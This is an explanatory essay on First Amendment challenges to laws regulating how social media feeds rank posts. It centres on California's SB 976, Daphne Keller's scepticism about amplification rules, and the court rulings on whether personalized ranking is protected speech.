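# First Amendment objections to regulating algorithmic amplification and ranking objectives

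## Ranking objectives and the constitutional tests they face

A law that tells a social media company how to rank posts can face a First Amendment challenge. Most large platforms order their feeds by predicted engagement, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Critics want platforms to rank for users' wellbeing, or for what users say they want, and some want the law to require it. Several legal scholars and civil liberties groups, including Daphne Keller, doubt that such a law would survive in court. Keller's 2021 essay *Amplification and Its Discontents* examines three models for regulating amplification, meaning features such as ranked feeds and recommendations that expose people to content beyond what basic hosting or transmission would. Other scholars reply that what a feed maximizes is a matter of product design, which the law may regulate.

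### How a feed orders posts

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a simplified design that many real systems share. When someone opens the app, the system gathers many posts that could be relevant, scores each one, and then adjusts the order to give the feed as a whole properties such as variety. Most of the personalization happens in the scoring. *Recommended Selves* (2026), citing the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that on social media the score usually estimates how people similar to the user have responded to similar posts.

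The ranking objective is the quantity, such as predicted watch time, that engineers build the algorithm to maximize when it orders posts. Teams choose the objective and check the results against it, so the feed involves human judgment even though nobody picks the individual posts.

A hypothetical example shows how much the ranking objective matters. A 16-year-old in California opens an app that has three posts to show. For each post, the system has predicted the chance that the user will click on it and the chance that, after reading it, they would later call it worth their time.

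| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of "worth my time" |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of two celebrities quarrelling | 30% | 10% |
| A friend's holiday photos | 20% | 50% |
| Guide to applying for student grants | 8% | 70% |

Given the same posts and predictions, ranking for engagement puts the clip first, then the photos, then the guide. Ranking for stated preference (what users say they want) reverses the order.

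A platform can also mix the two. Suppose it multiplies the click figure by a weight *w* and the other figure by 1 − *w*, then adds the results. The clip ranks first only when *w* is above 0.8. The friend's photos rank first when *w* is between 0.625 and 0.8, and the guide ranks first when *w* is below 0.625. "Engagement ranking" is therefore a matter of degree, which makes a statute about it harder to write.

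Real feeds show a similar gap. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange news posts as they wished and compared the results with a feed built to maximize engagement. Revealed preferences are what people appear to want, judging by their behaviour. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly shuffled feeds did. The contrast was sharpest at the top of the list, where the engagement feed gave less priority to trustworthiness. The study covered one age group sorting a limited pool of news, so the gap may be a different size in a feed full of friends' posts and videos. Even so, *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls engagement signals an often effective proxy for what people want, while warning that they can reward misleading, outrageous or addictive material.

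Wellbeing, a third quantity, is harder to measure. The app records clicks immediately, and the platform can survey the user the next day about a single post, such as the grant guide. A teenager's wellbeing develops over weeks and also depends on sleep, school, family and friends, so the platform can't measure it for a single post. The holiday photos might cheer the user up one evening but lower their mood if they are the fortieth enviable set that month. The user could also rate every post as worthwhile and still lose two hours of sleep to the feed. A platform could randomly assign people to different ranking rules and compare their wellbeing after some months, but this would give an average effect for a whole feed, while the scoring step needs a prediction for each post. Somebody also has to decide whether wellbeing means good mood, satisfaction with life or the absence of depression, and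 that decision may fall to the government if a statute requires wellbeing ranking.

### Four kinds of law

A legislature could intervene in this process in four ways, and the constitutional objections are not the same for each.

A law could ban a ranking objective, for instance by forbidding feeds that order posts by predicted clicks. The platform could then order posts by date, by users' stated preferences or by its staff's taste. The drafters would have to specify how much weight a feed may give to predicted clicks.

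A law could prescribe an objective. If it required feeds to maximize the "worth my time" score, the platform could lawfully rank the three posts in only one order, with the grant guide on top. A statutory duty to rank for wellbeing would be a law of this kind.

A state could require platforms to let users switch between, say, engagement-based and chronological ranking. The state would then take no position on which is better, but the company would have to build and offer an option it may not want.

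Finally, it could restrict the reach of specific kinds of content, such as posts that promote extreme dieting. The platform could leave its ranking objective unchanged, but it would have to check what each post is about and keep some posts out of its recommendations.

### What SB 976 requires

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), enacted in September 2024, is the main American test case for rules on personalized feeds, which use data about the individual user to choose or order posts. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the leading appellate opinion on it for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) quotes the legislature's findings that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one social media platform and that more than a third report using social media almost constantly.

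The central term is "addictive feed". Under the statutory text in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, a service provides one when it recommends, selects or prioritizes multiple pieces of user-generated or user-shared media based, "in whole or in part", on information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or the user's device. The statute makes seven exceptions. A service may respond to search terms that it does not keep linked to the user, and to privacy settings, accessibility settings or signals that the user is a minor. It may show posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see, if it uses no other data about the user and does not play video or audio automatically. It may also deliver private messages and, without autoplay, show the next item in an existing series from the same source. The other two exceptions cover information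 that is neither persistently linked to the user nor about past interactions with media, and ranking needed to comply with the Act.

The Act covers services that provide such a feed as a significant part of what they offer, whether or not they are social media platforms. It excludes sites where users interact only through commercial transactions or consumer reviews, and feeds that exist mainly for cloud storage.

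A covered service may not provide an addictive feed to a minor (anyone under 18 in California) without verifiable parental consent. Until the end of 2026, this applies only if the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is a minor, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. From January 1, 2027, a company will need a parent's consent unless it has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor. The state's proposed rules, in the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), would require age-checking methods whose accuracy a company can test and measure, a published report on those methods, and an appeals process. They would also require a company to get the minor's permission before it approaches a parent. The department is still reviewing public comments on the proposal, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting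 Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026).

The Act also requires a set of parental controls, most of them on by default. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, these settings

- limit the child to one hour a day on addictive feeds,
- block access to the service and its notifications from midnight to 6 a.m.,
- hide the number of likes and other feedback on posts within an addictive feed, and
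- make the account private, so that only the child's connections can see or respond to its posts.

A parent must also be able to require that the feed shown when the child opens the app use no personal data other than age. The one-hour limit applies only to the addictive feed. Since a minor cannot lawfully receive that feed without parental consent, the limit matters mainly for children whose parents have consented to the feed and not changed the default. A separate rule forbids sending minors notifications overnight and during school hours without parental consent. By September 2025, federal courts had blocked the notification rule, a requirement to publish yearly figures on minors, and the provision on hiding like counts.

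SB 976 bans one kind of ranking for minors unless a parent consents, and it prescribes no wellbeing objective. Its definition of an addictive feed depends on whether the service uses the user's data, not on the ranking's objective. Both orders of the three posts above would count as addictive feeds because both rest on predictions about this particular teenager, and so would a personalized feed that maximized the teenager's wellbeing. A list of the posts most clicked by the whole public would seem to fall outside the definition, although it rewards engagement, because it uses no data about the viewer. The California Attorney General maintains that the law "does not restrict content in any way", since minors can still search, follow accounts and see a chronological feed. Court rulings on SB 976 therefore bear on wellbeing ranking only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for a law that prescribes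 an objective.

In September 2026, California enacted a further law, which bans providing "addictive features" to users under 16 (CalMatters, *AB 1709*, 2026). Meta, Google and TikTok sued in early November to stop it before it takes effect in January (Lecher, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, 2026).

### The questions a court asks

A court first asks whether the government has acted, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. If Instagram chose to rank posts by survey answers, a user whose posts ranked lower as a result would have no First Amendment claim against it. A statute that the attorney general can enforce is government action, and no one disputes this in the SB 976 litigation.

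Next the court asks whether the regulated activity is speech. Companies argue that ranking is editorial judgment because it selects and arranges speech, including other people's, as a newspaper does on its front page. The First Amendment protects editorial judgment when it is expressive. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court left open how far this protection extends to feeds that respond only to what users do. If a ranking is not speech, and the law does not burden the speech of the people who post and read, the state needs only a rational basis for its rule, which is an easy standard to meet.

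If the law does burden speech, the court decides whether it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message, as a ban on recommending posts about extreme dieting would. A law that distinguishes speech by its function or purpose is also content-based if that distinction is a proxy for topic. A content-neutral law burdens speech without regard to its message. It can be hard to tell which kind a law is. NetChoice, the trade association that challenged SB 976, argued that the exemption for shopping and review sites made the entire Act content-based. Nelson called this "a close question" and held that the exemption was neutral, because the Supreme Court has treated rules that single out commercial solicitation as neutral.

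Content-based laws are presumptively unconstitutional and face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

In practice, strict and intermediate scrutiny differ mostly in how the state must address alternatives. Suppose California wants teenagers to sleep more and restricts how feeds rank posts at night. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger can point to a voluntary filter or a campaign to educate parents, and the law will probably fail unless the state can explain why those would not work. Intermediate scrutiny lets the state choose a somewhat less precise restriction. The Ninth Circuit panel applied both tests to SB 976's default settings. It blocked the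 like-count rule under strict scrutiny and left the private-account rule in force under intermediate scrutiny.

### Facial and as-applied challenges

The outcome also depends on how a company frames its lawsuit. In an as-applied challenge, the company argues that the law violates its rights when applied to its own feed. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to hold the law invalid across its applications, and it can rely on the speech of people who are not parties to the suit.

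Facial challenges are hard to win because the challenger must first establish everything the law covers and then show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Proving the law invalid for a few platforms is not enough if its full reach is unknown. NetChoice's challenge to SB 976's feed restrictions failed on this point. Nelson questioned whether the Act reached the personalized parts of ESPN.com, chess.com or Airbnb, found no evidence in the record about how such services' algorithms work, and conceded that current doctrine may make the required showing unrealistic.

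NetChoice's as-applied challenge to the same restrictions failed for a related reason. A feed's First Amendment protection may depend on how its algorithm works, so the panel agreed with the trial judge that NetChoice's members had to take part themselves. The association has more than a hundred members, but it named six platforms that it thought the Act covered and described how three of them work. The default settings were easier to judge facially because they impose the same duty on every covered service and raise the same speech question each time. A law that prescribed one ranking objective for every platform would also impose a uniform duty, but the ranking choices it displaced would still differ from platform to platform.

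Meta, TikTok and Google's YouTube then brought their own challenges and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case proceeds. To get one, a challenger must show, among other things, that it will probably win. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to grant one against the feed rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The dispute is now back at the Ninth Circuit, where the state filed its defence of the restrictions in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

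## Keller's case against regulating amplification

In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), Daphne Keller asks whether Congress could reduce the harm that some posts do by limiting how far platforms spread them, and calls herself "largely a skeptic". Keller directs platform regulation at Stanford's Program in Law, Science & Technology. Until 2015 she was an associate general counsel at Google, where she advised on content-restriction laws in many countries and spent a lot of time with the engineers who built the ranking algorithms. She discloses this in the essay and warns that the job probably shaped her policy preferences.

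Keller defines amplification broadly, including Facebook's ranked feed, YouTube's recommendations, Google's search results and mass forwarding on WhatsApp, where no algorithm ranks anything. She leaves out advertising, as well as ranking that discriminates, shuts out competitors or invades privacy. She focuses on harmful or illegal posts that reach too many people, while critics of engagement ranking also object to the sleep people lose to harmless posts.

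Keller sorts possible laws by what they would restrict. A law could make platforms liable for amplifying speech that is already illegal, such as defamation. It could extend that liability to lawful but harmful speech, such as medical misinformation. Or it could limit amplification regardless of what the posts are about.

### Demoting illegal posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields American platforms from most liability for what their users post. A law against amplifying illegal speech might remove the shield when a platform recommends a defamatory post and keep it when the platform merely hosts one. Supporters reason that such a law should be easier to defend, since the post stays online. Keller's main argument is that the First Amendment makes no such allowance:

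1. A law that burdens speech because of its content faces the same scrutiny as a law that bans it.
2. Companies that face liability for other people's speech suppress lawful speech to protect themselves, and a law that pushes them too far violates the First Amendment.
3. A duty to demote illegal posts burdens speech because of its content, and platforms would over-enforce it just as they over-enforce duties to delete.
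4. A duty to demote therefore meets the same constitutional obstacles as a duty to delete.

Keller's first premise comes from *United States v. Playboy* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cable operators limit access to sexual programming. The Court held that the difference between burdening speech and banning it is "but a matter of degree". Congress could instead have relied on technology that blocks a channel household by household. Although the law regulated cable operators, Playboy, which supplied programming, challenged it and won on the basis of its own First Amendment rights. Keller argues that a law addressed to platforms can likewise violate the rights of the people who post on them.

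One of Keller's lower-court examples is closer to ranking, because it concerned only the prominence of speech that was online either way. A federal appeals court held that the Federal Election Commission could not restrict speech more tightly in the title of a web page than in the text below.

Keller relies on *Smith v. California* (1959) for the second premise. The Court there rejected a law that made booksellers strictly liable for obscene books, because a bookseller who feared liability would also stop selling lawful ones. It called the resulting censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". Keller sees the same caution in online platforms. Ecuador's government, for example, used bogus copyright notices to get American platforms to take down critical news reports. Automated filters make similar mistakes because they cannot tell terrorist propaganda from journalism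 about it. Ranking algorithms are no better suited to legal judgment, since they can make money while often being wrong, as when they repeatedly show Keller, a lawyer, advertisements for law school.

Keller argues that if platforms could reliably identify illegal posts, the law should require them to delete those posts. If they cannot, a duty to demote illegal posts will lead them to demote some lawful posts by mistake, and the people who wrote them may never notice.

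American courts require the same narrow tailoring whether a law leads to demotion or deletion, though Keller accepts that some foreign courts might be more lenient about demotion because a mistaken demotion harms the speaker less. She also acknowledges that the American approach has a drawback. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in a 2004 dissent that if the law allows nothing between a total ban and inaction, governments may act against speech they would have tolerated in a less visible place.

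A bill of this kind, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, had already come before Congress. It would have removed Section 230 protection from platforms with more than 50 million users when they algorithmically promoted content tied to certain terrorism and civil rights claims. Platforms would have kept the protection for chronological feeds, feeds ranked by users' votes and search results. In *One Law, Six Hurdles*, Keller (2021) tested the bill against a checklist from her earlier post, *Six Constitutional Hurdles for Platform Speech Regulation* (2021), and found significant problems on four of the six points.

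One of the civil rights statutes covers conspiracies to hinder federal officials, so a platform might have to decide whether it could still recommend a post urging friends to boycott the census. The bill also applied to whole accounts and groups, so people would have lost an audience for their lawful posts too. Keller suspected that platforms might simply delete whatever they were not supposed to amplify under the bill, because knowing enough about a post to demote it can expose a company to liability under other laws.

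The argument is strong against laws that single out kinds of posts but weaker against a rule about the ranking objective. The *Playboy* passage equates content-based burdens with content-based bans, so a court must still decide whether a given ranking rule is content-based. *Smith* depends on a company having to judge other people's speech under threat of liability, but a ban on ranking by predicted clicks would not require anyone to decide whether a post is defamatory.

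### Does the First Amendment protect reach?

Keller's first premise is that access to an audience is part of the speech that the First Amendment protects. Miller (2021) writes in *Amplified Speech* that the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about this.

The Court treats the volume of loudspeakers in streets and parks as part of the manner of speaking and applies intermediate scrutiny. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949) it upheld a city's ban on loud sound trucks, although they were a cheap way to reach people. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) it let New York control the sound at concerts in Central Park, and held that a possible loss of audience was "of no consequence". The Court gives far more protection to spending on mass media. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it struck down caps on campaign spending because they reduced the quantity of expression. Miller argues that by "quantity" the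 Court mostly meant the number of listeners.

Miller thinks the Court has this backwards. People need an audience to test their ideas and to win respect, but half a million listeners do little more for either purpose than a hundred. Past some audience size, the right to reach people rests on its value to democratic debate. Miller would therefore let the government regulate mass amplification under intermediate scrutiny, provided that the regulation favours no viewpoint and actually helps voters hear a range of views.

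*Playboy* still applies to content-based laws. The sound-truck ban in *Kovacs* applied to every message, Keller cites that case when she discusses neutral caps on virality, and Miller would also insist on content neutrality. Miller's cases undercut the broader claim, which Keller sometimes makes, that any law reducing the visibility of speech faces strict scrutiny. Miller discusses a rule against sorting posts solely by popular engagement, but expects it to face serious constitutional problems if platforms have the same kind of speech rights as individuals. Miller's justification is also about informing voters, so a state that wanted to protect teenagers' sleep would need a different one.

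Cobbe and Singh (2019), whom Keller cites as disagreeing with her, go further in *Regulating Recommending*, arguing that nobody has a fundamental right to have a platform amplify their speech. Users would still be free to post, search and share, so a law about recommending could "largely sidestep" the free-expression problem. Under their proposal, users would get recommendations only if they opted in, and platforms would have a responsibility not to recommend material such as white supremacism or posts promoting eating disorders. A platform that systematically failed would lose permission to recommend user-generated content.

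Cobbe and Singh write about European and British law, and the first step of their argument is not enough in the United States. The commentator Dennis Prager sued YouTube for disfavouring his videos and lost, because YouTube is a private company. Keller points out that this defence would not be available if a statute had caused the same treatment. Someone with no right to be recommended by YouTube may still have a right not to have the government forbid the recommendation.

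Cobbe and Singh have a partial answer to *Smith*. Their regulator would look for patterns rather than punish single mistakes, and platforms could keep recommending posts that were hard to classify, so they would have less reason to suppress everything doubtful. Somebody would still have to define the forbidden categories, which Cobbe and Singh admit is difficult. Their opt-in rule avoids that problem and resembles the user controls that Keller prefers.

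### Demoting lawful posts

A law against amplifying lawful but harmful speech would lead to the same over-enforcement, and it would also need a new legal definition of harmful speech. Keller saw these problems first-hand after the European Union's highest court ruled in 2014 that search engines must, on request, remove some links to personal information even when the page itself is legal. Google's lawyers had to decide how many years a convicted drunk driver must wait before hiding the conviction, and whether it mattered that the person now drove for a living. By the time of the essay, Google had assessed about 4 million web pages. Keller doubts that any regulator could carefully review disputes on that scale, which would leave platforms to work out the new rules themselves.

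The best American precedent for regulating amplification comes from broadcasting. In *FCC v. Pacifica* (1978), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission penalize a radio station for airing a profane comedy routine that would have been legal in a club. The Court reasoned that radio could intrude on unwilling listeners at home and that children might be listening. But in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court refused to apply broadcasting rules to the internet, partly because people seldom came across indecent material there by accident.

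Keller concedes that this part of *Reno* may not fit a feed that recommends things nobody searched for. A few large companies also control more of what people see online now than in 1997. She still thinks a law of this kind would probably fail.

### The platform's own message

Keller also argues that a ranking is the platform's own speech because it conveys a message, even if only "I predict that you'll like this". She compares a feed to an anthology, where copyright law protects the editor's selection and arrangement separately from the authors' essays. Lower courts had accepted similar claims from the search engines Baidu and Google.

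Keller gives this argument little weight when a law targets illegal posts, because a platform that removes too much has made its own mistake, and a rich platform can hire more lawyers. The argument matters more when a law dictates how the platform ranks everything.

Keller's main example is a law requiring chronological feeds. Such a law might be content-neutral toward users, like a megaphone ban that applies to every speaker. But she thinks it would not be neutral toward platforms, because it would prevent them from expressing particular messages. A platform could no longer use ranking to tell a user that it expects them to like a post, or to show its view of medical advice by moving it up or down, while CNN and Fox News could still promote whatever they chose.

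Keller also objects on practical grounds that accounts posting every few seconds would fill a chronological feed. If 50 people shared the same post, the platform would have to either show it 50 times or depart from strict date order. It also could not demote posts that come close to breaking its rules, and Facebook says such posts attract more reactions.

The neutrality argument may be too broad. If a law is content-based because it rules out the message "I predict that you'll like this", then almost any limit on personalized ranking is content-based, even if the legislature doesn't care what the posts are about. Keller calls her conclusions on these newer questions "relatively tentative". *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided three years after her paper, dealt directly with platforms' expressive rights.

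### The options Keller prefers

The first option is a virality cap, which she calls a circuit breaker. A platform could amplify any post until it reached a fixed number of views or a fixed hourly rate of growth. The rule would apply to every subject but fall hardest on breaking news, including videos like the one of George Floyd's death. It could also protect people who are already famous. If no account could grow by more than 10 percent a day, an activist with 1,000 followers could gain at most 100 on the first day, while a celebrity with 10 million could gain a million. A cap would also do nothing about harm that builds up slowly. And it would silence the same "I predict that you'll like this" message as a chronological mandate, only less often, so it is hard to see why the cap should count as neutral if the mandate does not.

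Keller is more hopeful about privacy law, which could give users the right to decide which of their data a platform may use for ranking. A user might exclude anything they clicked on too quickly or too late at night. People whose posts lost reach as a result would have a weak First Amendment claim, because other users would have chosen not to listen. The platform could still object that the government was reducing its freedom to rank. Keller expects such a law to meet heavy resistance because it would hurt platforms' profits. Facebook reported that one voluntary change, which demoted posts from pages that users followed, cut use of the site by 50 million hours a day.

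Competition law might help too. With dozens of rival networks, no single ranking would shape what so many people see. But people join the networks their friends use, so if the government broke up Facebook, users might drift back to a single network. Middleware is meant to avoid this problem. The large platform would keep hosting the posts, and outside companies or groups would offer their own ways of ranking them. One user could pick a church's ranking and another Fox News's. Keller thinks the First Amendment would give platforms little help against competition measures. But middleware would be very complicated to build, and outside rankers would need access to data without exposing users' private information. More choice also would not help people who worry that others will choose badly.

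Keller sees less promise in consumer protection law. She rejects the usual comparison between regulating an unhealthy feed and keeping unsafe food off the shelves, because "speech is not food". The Court drew the same distinction in *Smith* when it said that the government may make food sellers inspect their goods strictly, but that freedom of speech prevents it from asking the same of booksellers. This argument defeats laws that treat certain posts as junk. It applies less to rules on how the product works, such as a limit on autoplay, and the case for design-based regulation starts from that difference.

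A law could instead make platforms explain their algorithms, as food companies list ingredients. Keller would welcome the information, but a company might argue that the law forces it to speak. An appeals court had recently struck down a similar Maryland requirement for political advertising.

### Better selves and government ranking criteria

Keller agrees with much of the criticism of engagement ranking. She writes that our clicks seem to show "a real demand for junk". She doubts that advertising is the main cause, since people also buy gossip magazines at the checkout and pass on false stories through WhatsApp, which carries no ads. She worries about ranking based on rapid, half-conscious behaviour, and argues that many people would choose differently if they could consult their "better selves".

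This is the gap between revealed and stated preferences, and Keller uses it to support user control. If clicks do not show what people really want, a law that lets them choose a different ranking serves their autonomy. The teenager in the earlier example could choose to rank the grant guide above the celebrity quarrel. A law that imposed that order on every teenager would need another justification, because some may want the quarrel even after thinking it over. Keller says little about people who never open the settings menu, and the default would still determine most of what they see.

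The essay does not settle whether Congress could require platforms to rank for wellbeing. In her conclusion, Keller lists the idea that lawmakers "might simply dictate ranking criteria based on policy goals" among the questions she has not examined. She comes closest to addressing it when she discusses chronological feeds and objects to replacing a platform's preferred algorithm with the state's. That objection would also apply to a wellbeing mandate, but it rests on the platform's rights, not on the *Playboy* and *Smith* argument that takes up most of the essay.

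Since *Moody*, Keller has continued to focus on government control of lawful speech. In *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, Keller (2025) accepts that lawmakers are right to worry about platforms' power over public debate, but argues that they too often respond by giving the government power to set new speech rules. In the version on Tech Policy Press, she reports that lower courts had ruled against state laws that only required platforms to "mitigate" harms from speech. Platform trade associations brought most of the cases, so the rulings mostly address platforms' rights, but she stresses that such laws can violate users' rights too. A statute requiring platforms to reduce harm to wellbeing would be open to the same objection if the harm came from what posts say, though the objection would be harder to make if the harm came from the hours a teenager spends scrolling.

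In March 2026 Keller testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about Section 230. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230* (2026) shows her saying that the law is "not sacrosanct", but that she had yet to see an alternative she thought would improve on it. She also warned about jawboning, the informal pressure officials put on companies to change what they carry. Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) quotes her as saying that "all of our speech is very dependent on these big private companies". Middleware would reduce that dependence, because an official who wanted to influence what people see would have to pressure many separate rankers.

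## Whether a ranked feed is protected speech

Keller's objection to a law that dictates ranking depends on the ranking being the platform's own speech. The Supreme Court addressed that question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but only for feeds in which platforms apply content standards.

### The platforms' argument

In Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the company says it sued California to defend its own First Amendment rights. Google and TikTok make much the same case, which runs roughly as follows:

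1. Selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression.
2. A ranked feed selects and arranges other people's speech.
3. A different ranking objective produces a different selection and arrangement.
4. A law that bans or prescribes an objective therefore restricts the platform's expression.

The Supreme Court has often protected people who compile speech. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organizers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey. The ranking objective also affects how a feed is arranged, as the earlier example of the three posts showed.

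But not every arrangement of speech expresses something. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress pressure law schools into admitting military recruiters, because a school that hosts job interviews is not speaking. The companies therefore have to show that a personalized feed carries a message of their own. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) quotes the messages they claim. YouTube tells users that they will probably find the videos "interesting and enriching", TikTok adds that the videos are "consistent with our values", and Meta tells users that its services reflect their interests. All three resemble the message Keller found in a ranking, "I predict that you'll like this".

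### What *Moody* settled

*Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted large platforms from removing or demoting posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

Kagan wrote that choosing which third-party speech to include in a compilation, and then organizing it, is "expressive activity of its own". Platforms make expressive choices when they use their content standards to decide what a feed will show or "how the display will be ordered and organized". Ranking can therefore be expression, at least when it applies a platform's views about content.

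In footnote 5 of the majority opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, Justice Kagan left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Such feeds give people what they appear to want "without any regard to independent content standards".

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same problem in a concurrence. She asked what would follow if an algorithm "just presents automatically to each user" whatever it predicts the user will like. She also suggested that technology may weaken the link between a platform's actions and any human judgment. Her doubts carry some weight because she supplied the fifth vote for the majority's discussion of Facebook and YouTube.

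Lawyers disagree about how binding that discussion is. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that supports California, calls it dicta, meaning remarks the Court did not need to make to decide the case. Kagan wrote that it "should inform the courts' further consideration," and both sides in California rely on it.

### Prediction without an editorial standard

In the *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars*, EPIC and eighteen scholars, including Danielle Citron, Woodrow Hartzog and Shoshana Zuboff, gave the trial court the fullest reply to the platforms. They accept that content moderation can be expressive. When Meta's staff write a rule against hate speech, for example, they judge what posts mean and decide that some are unfit to publish.

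They argue that behavioural profiling involves no such judgment. Its designers built the system "to evaluate users, not messages", so it would promote a post about knitting and a post about self-harm for the same reason. Staff set the goal of maximising use of the platform, and the system works out its own rules for reaching it. The results often include material that the company says it does not want to publish.

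EPIC concludes that a feed has expressive and functional parts, and that a state may regulate the functional ones. Limits on the use of personal data do not make a company carry a message it rejects or drop one it wants to send. EPIC also supported California at the Ninth Circuit a year earlier, in its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Tech Justice Law Project* (2025).

In that appeal, which NetChoice mostly lost in September 2025, Nelson described a spectrum. At one end, the First Amendment probably protects an algorithm that promotes the platform's own message, much as human editors do. An algorithm that reflects "users' revealed preferences to them" is at the other end and is probably not expressive. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the stronger the company's claim to protection. Nelson did not place any platform on the spectrum. He called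 the question novel and the record thin, and added that artificial intelligence raises further doubts.

When Meta, Google and TikTok then sued in their own names, Davila had evidence about how each system works. All three first apply their content rules, which exclude some posts from consideration and demote others, and then score the posts that remain. Meta's models, for instance, estimate the chance that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish the video, and the system combines these estimates into a single score.

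Davila found that the scoring stage was not expressive, at least on the evidence so far. He wrote that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He adopted an image from the hearing, in which the company tells each user "we think you will like ____" and a model fills in the blank from the user's data. In content moderation, people fill in the blank themselves, for example by deciding that they don't want nudity on the platform.

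He also thought that moderation carries a "moral valence" that personalization lacks. A platform that bans hate speech conveys that hate speech is bad, but showing someone a run of cat videos conveys no opinion of cats, and the platform's executives may not have one.

The companies answered that people had at least chosen the objective. Davila replied that setting out to maximize engagement is not an expressive message either. This part of the order matters most for laws about ranking objectives, because it means that a company expresses nothing by choosing engagement. The same reasoning seems to cover a feed ranked by users' "worth my time" ratings, which reflects their stated preferences. YouTube's engineers already describe their goal as long-term satisfaction, and that did not change the result. A feed ranked for civility is different, because the company's staff must decide what counts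 as civil. So on Davila's view, a platform has a weaker First Amendment claim for engagement ranking than for ranking that promotes its own values.

The companies also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to tailor sales pitches without the doctors' consent. California's SB 976 likewise limits the data a company may use to decide what to show someone. Judge Davila answered that a sales pitch is speech with or without the data, while the companies had not shown that a personalized feed is speech at all. If an appeals court decides that such a feed is speech, *Sorrell* becomes a serious problem for California.

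### Objections to the mirror theory

Clay Calvert, who writes on the First Amendment for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that real feeds combine value judgments with giving people what they want, and that a court cannot separate the two. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights, Users' Interests*, Calvert (2026) points to the word "solely" in Kagan's footnote. Kagan had just observed that the platforms' content guidelines contain many judgments about which speech deserves promotion, and that these "show up in Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds".

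Meta made a similar argument, and Davila rejected it, writing that some moderation does not make the entire feed expressive. The disagreement is about whether a court should examine the feed as a whole or each component. Calvert's argument is stronger if the court examines the whole feed, because none of these feeds ignores content standards. But the scoring models, examined separately, come close to what the footnote describes. *Moody* gives some support to both approaches. Kagan wrote about main feeds as finished products, but she tied their expressiveness to content-moderation choices, and Barrett expected the answer to vary "from function to function".

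Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, doubts that moderation and recommendation can be separated so cleanly. In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), he points out that a lot of moderation doesn't remove anything. Meta has long had a policy of reducing the reach of some posts, and YouTube leaves "borderline" videos up but does not recommend them. Staff write these rules, which express the kind of value judgment that Davila wants, and the ranking system carries them out. Davila had noted that recommendation systems sometimes promote posts that violate the company's own standards, and he took this as a sign that the two processes are separate. Masnick concludes the opposite, because the company fixes such a failure by changing the ranking.

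Masnick is right about the engineering, but his point is a weaker objection to SB 976 than he suggests. Davila accepts that the First Amendment protects demotion as well as removal, and the Act limits only the use of data about the user. A platform that halves the score of every post promoting extreme dieting could still do so in a teenager's non-personalized feed. A law that required feeds to maximize only the "worth my time" score would forbid that adjustment, because the platform could no longer apply its own standards in the ranking. Masnick's objection is therefore much stronger against a law that prescribes a ranking objective than against one that limits the use of data.

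Both critics also attack the idea of moral valence. Davila cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and mentioned that the First Amendment protects moral judgments about art. As Techdirt notes, the Court did not say that the First Amendment protects only moral judgments. Publishers of tabloids and pulp fiction choose whatever they think will excite their readers, and nobody thinks they lose their rights by doing so.

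The older cases also pose a problem for Davila's reasoning here. His order quotes the statement in *Hurley* that speech does not need a "narrow, succinctly articulable message" to be protected. The Court in *Hurley* distinguished the parade from cable television, where viewers choose among unrelated programs, and a personalized feed looks more like cable. But in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court had already held that cable operators engage in protected speech when they choose which channels to carry.

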